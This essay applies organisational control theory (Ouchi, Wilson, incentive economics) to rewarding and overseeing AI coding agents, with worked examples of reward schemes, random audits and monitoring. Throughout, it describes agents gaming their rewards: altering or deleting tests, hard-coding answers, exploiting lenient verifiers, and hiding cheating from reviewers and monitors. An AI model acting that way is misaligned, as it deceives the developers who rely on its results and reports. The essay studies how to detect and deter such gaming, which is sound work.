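In Ouchi's example of a tin-can factory, the cans will be good even if nobody inspects them, as long as every worker and machine follows the right steps. Nobody can write rules that make someone a successful fashion buyer, but a boutique can measure how much of a buyer's stock sells and at what discount. The Apollo managers could specify every step and also see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi argues that when both checks are possible, the cheaper one is normally the better choice, but one Apollo failure would have cost so much that hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step.

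A research laboratory has no rules for making discoveries, and people may take fifty years to appreciate one. Ouchi thinks such organisations have to choose people whose long training has taught them to value good work, and then rely on those values. He calls this *clan control*.

Ouchi also argues that controlling work through market prices takes far fewer people than supervising it. At one company, 22 purchasing employees bought about 100,000 different parts a year by comparing manufacturers' bids, without checking how the parts were made. The company's warehouse, where foremen watched people work, employed about 1,400. These headcounts are weaker evidence than they seem, because moving boxes takes many people however they are supervised. The warehouse also had fewer managers for its size, about one in nine employees compared with one in seven in purchasing.

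The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government work in his book *Bureaucracy* (1989) by whether managers can observe outputs and outcomes. Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, points out that by outputs Wilson meant what staff do from day to day, which is closer to process. She applied his four types to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development:

- *Production*: managers can observe both the work and its outcome, as when staff pay income support to older people.
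- *Procedural*: they can observe the work but not the outcome, as with policy advice.
- *Craft*: they can observe the outcome but not the work, as when staff use their own judgement to help people find jobs.
- *Coping*: they can observe neither, as in social work to protect people at risk.

The natural rule is to check whatever managers can observe, but this leaves no good measure for coping work, where they can observe neither outputs nor outcomes. Real jobs also do not always fit one type. Tavich notes that paying income support includes preventing fraud, which takes more judgement and is harder to observe than making payments. Wilson himself advised using the scheme "with caution".

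Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, classified over 20,000 objectives of American federal agencies by whether success depended on the agency's own programmes or on other people and conditions. They found that politicisation was associated with worse performance in production and craft agencies, as Wilson's theory predicts. This suggests his types reflect real differences, but it does not show that agencies do better when they choose measures by type.

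### An agent whose methods its overseers do not understand

The two schemes classify a coding agent differently. Its developer can record every command and edit, so its work would count as observable under Wilson's scheme. But a reviewer who reads the whole record may still not know whether an unfamiliar approach will produce working software. Under Ouchi's scheme, the agent would therefore belong with the fashion buyer and be judged by its results.

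That advice depends on measuring the results well. If the tests cover only some cases, or the agent can tamper with them, the developer's situation is closer to the research laboratory's. Ouchi warns that control based on unreliable measures is likely to "systematically reward a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". His alternative is to rely on people's values, but a developer cannot assume that training has given an agent the right ones. The developer would have to infer them from the agent's behaviour, using the same unreliable measures.

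However, knowledge of the process is usually partial. A reviewer who doesn't know the best way to fix a bug can still recognise that deleting a failing test is wrong. She can therefore check for forbidden steps and leave the choice of method to the agent.

The choice of measure also depends on how the score will be used. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, agree with DeepSeek that the case for step scores is stronger for choosing between finished answers than for reinforcement learning. A developer might therefore use step scores to pick the best of ten patches, but not to train the agent.

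### Rewarding process only when the result is correct

If no single measure is good enough, a developer can combine several. One way, described earlier, is to fade out the process reward during training. Another is to pay the process reward only when the result is correct, as Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did with a model that writes programs. Their reward was:

reward = format + result + result × process

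The format score is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The result score is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A trained judge model gives the reasoning a process score between 0 and 1.

Without the multiplication, a failing program with perfect-looking reasoning would earn 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A working program with reasoning that scored 0 would earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the working one. With the multiplication, the failing program earns 1 and the working one still earns 2.

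Fan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and averaged its scores across several programming benchmarks. The untrained model scored 50.4, the model trained without the process reward scored 54.9, and the one trained with the conditional process reward scored 58.5. When they simply added the process score to the reward, that score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, while performance on programming problems stagnated. Weighting the process score by the share of tests passed worked better than simply adding it, but worse than requiring the program to pass every test.

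Given 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, the judge picked the sound one only 62.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Because of the condition, its mistakes can change the ranking of working programs but cannot put a failing program above a working one. Fan and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters and fairly short replies, so larger agents that work for hours might respond differently.

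When every attempt at a problem fails, the conditional reward also cannot show the agent which attempt came closest, because failed attempts receive no process score. The process score can still separate good reasoning from bad when all the attempts pass.

*RLPF* (2026) addresses this problem with a similar scheme, but rewards fast programs instead of good reasoning. Failed programs earn up to 0.10 depending on how far they get, while every correct program earns at least 0.15, and more if it runs fast. This lets the agent learn from its failures without ever scoring a failed program above a correct one.

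All these schemes depend on the check that decides whether a result is correct. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes agents that were rewarded whenever their repaired code compiled, meaning that a computer could translate it into runnable form. The share of repairs that compiled rose early and then declined, while the share that also worked correctly stagnated or fell slightly. Adding a check on what the code did led to steady improvement.

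In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the automatic checker accepted some wrong answers. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training began, so the agent had many examples of successful cheating to learn from. If a developer gave the process reward only when such a checker accepted the answer, almost all the rewarded answers would end up being wrong.

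### Auditing another link at random

A funder can also base the reward on one link and check another on a random sample of the work. The reward is still easy to calculate, and the agent cannot tell which work the funder will check. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes a similar proposal by Bevan and Hood (2004) for the English health service. Bevan and Hood wanted more randomness in how officials assessed hospitals, and compared it to an exam with unpredictable questions, where the safest course for students is to study the whole syllabus.

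The amount of auditing needed to deter gaming depends partly on the penalty. Suppose a coding agent averages 0.6 points per patch for honest work and 1 point for gaming the tests. A reviewer reads the steps behind one patch in ten and recognises gaming half the time, so she catches 5 per cent of gamed patches. Gaming then averages less than honest work only if the penalty for each patch caught exceeds 8 points, because 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6. If the developer can only cancel the point that a gamed patch earned, the reviewer has to read more than 80 per cent of patches.

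Large, rare penalties make the reward noisy in training, and an honest patch that the reviewer misjudges receives the same heavy penalty. The agent may also learn to game in ways the reviewer misses. If she then recognises only a tenth of the gaming in the patches she reads, the penalty has to exceed 40 points. The sample must be random, since an agent can learn to cheat on short patches if the reviewer reads only long ones.

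### Keeping the weights uncertain

A principal who rewards several measures can hide how much each will count. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News* rankings, whose weights were disclosed. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise the typical entry score, or created jobs for their graduates to raise the employment rate.

Ederer and colleagues model an agent with two tasks, one easier than the other. Only the agent knows which is easier, and the principal wants work on both. They show that no set of linear pay rates known in advance, even one that lets the agent choose between contracts, can get the agent to work on both tasks regardless of which is easier. The principal can do better by committing to pick one of two pay formulas at random after the agent has done the work.

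Suppose the agent divides four units of effort between the tasks. A coin toss will decide which task earns 3 points per unit and which earns 1. If the agent puts all four units into one task, it scores either 12 or 4, for an average of 8. If it puts two units into each task, it scores 8 whichever way the coin falls. An agent that dislikes risk will therefore balance its effort, even if one task is slightly easier.

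Under this uncertainty, an agent that does not balance its effort perfectly still bears some risk and wants higher pay in return. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better than hidden weights if the agent has no private knowledge about the tasks, if it hardly minds risk, or if the principal does not care much about balance. Hidden weights work best when the agent strongly dislikes risk and one task is only a little easier than the other.

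The dependence on risk aversion is a problem for AI training, which usually aims to maximise average reward. Both ways of dividing the effort average 8 points, so an agent that finds one task slightly easier would put all its effort into that task. Over many updates, random weights have roughly the same effect as fixed weights set at their average.

A developer can encourage balance without relying on risk aversion by rewarding the lower of the two scores. If an agent has four units of effort and each adds 1 point to a score, splitting them equally earns 2 points, and putting them all into one task earns nothing. But the agent then gains most from gaming whichever measure is harder for it to raise honestly.

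### Watching without rewarding

People have no reason to game a measure that carries no reward, so it can show whether a rewarded measure still tracks the goal. In the Kenyan trial, separate exams that earned teachers no reward provided this check. AI developers can do something similar by hiding a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade the model during reinforcement learning.

People watch a measure in order to act on it, and acting on it can favour agents that game it. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one whose record shows the least cheating. The developer has selected for a clean record, even though no version was rewarded for one in training, and the chosen version may be the best at hiding its cheating. Fixing the tests that the agents exploited is safer, because it removes the opportunity to cheat without favouring agents that leave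 fewer traces.

A measure that developers monitor can also change even if they never train the model on it directly. The same model writes the reasoning and the final answer, so training it on answers may alter how it reasons. Developers therefore need to check periodically that the measure still tracks what it used to, for example by planting a known exploit and seeing whether its use appears in the model's written reasoning.

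### Choosing measures for a coding agent

Suppose a company is training a coding agent to fix bugs in its software. It could measure the computing power the agent uses, have reviewers read its steps, run automated tests, or count the faults users report within three months. The ratings below are judgements based on how similar measures have behaved elsewhere.

| Measure | Likely gaming | Fidelity | Delay | Cost |
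|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used (input) | Giving up early, or pointless work if more use earns more | Very low | None | Very low |
| Review of steps (process) | Persuasive explanations and checks run for show | Moderate | Minutes to days | High |
| Tests passed (output) | Hard-coded answers, altered tests | High for the cases tested | Seconds | Low once the tests exist |
| Faults after three months (outcome) | Avoiding risky repairs, hiding error messages | Highest, but misses unnoticed faults | Three months | Moderate |

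Fault reports come closest to the goal, but they would make a poor reward. They arrive too late for most training, and a programmer has to work out which patch caused each fault. A broken patch to a feature nobody uses will draw no complaints. Rewarding a low fault count would also favour code that fails silently over code that warns the user.

The company could instead use each measure for a different purpose. It would limit computing power but pay no reward for using more or less. The agent would earn a reward only if its patch passed tests that it could not read or edit. A reviewer would read the steps behind a random fifth of the patches that passed, and cancel the reward if she found cheating. The company would track fault reports to see how well the tests and reviews were working, but would not base the agent's reward on them.

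Now suppose the agent submits 1,000 patches, of which 200 are bad. The reviewer recognises 80 per cent of the cheating in the patches she reads, but honest mistakes look reasonable to her. Users report half of the remaining faults that they could notice.

| Problem | Bad patches | Caught by tests | Caught by review | Reported by users | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the tests | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
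| Passes by cheating | 50 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Honest mistake outside the tests | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Security hole nobody notices | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 8 | 41 | 51 |

The tests alone would let through 100 bad patches. With all the measures in use, 51 remain undetected after three months, and the 41 that users reported have already caused trouble. The review catches only eight, but it also lets the company estimate how common cheating is. It covers a fifth of the patches and detects 80 per cent of the cheating in them, so eight cases imply about 50 in total. The review is worth having under Holmström's informativeness principle because it provides evidence of cheating that the test results don't contain.

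Reviewing all 900 patches that pass would catch 40 of the cheats instead of eight. At half an hour per patch, the reviews would take 450 hours instead of 90, and the number of undetected bad patches would fall only from 51 to 35. Most of those 35 would be honest mistakes and security holes, which this reviewer cannot recognise. The company could do more to reduce these by turning each reported fault into a new test and hiring a specialist to look for security holes. If the software controlled a medical device, though, Ouchi's reasoning about Apollo would justify reviewing every patch, because even one undetected cheat could kill a patient.
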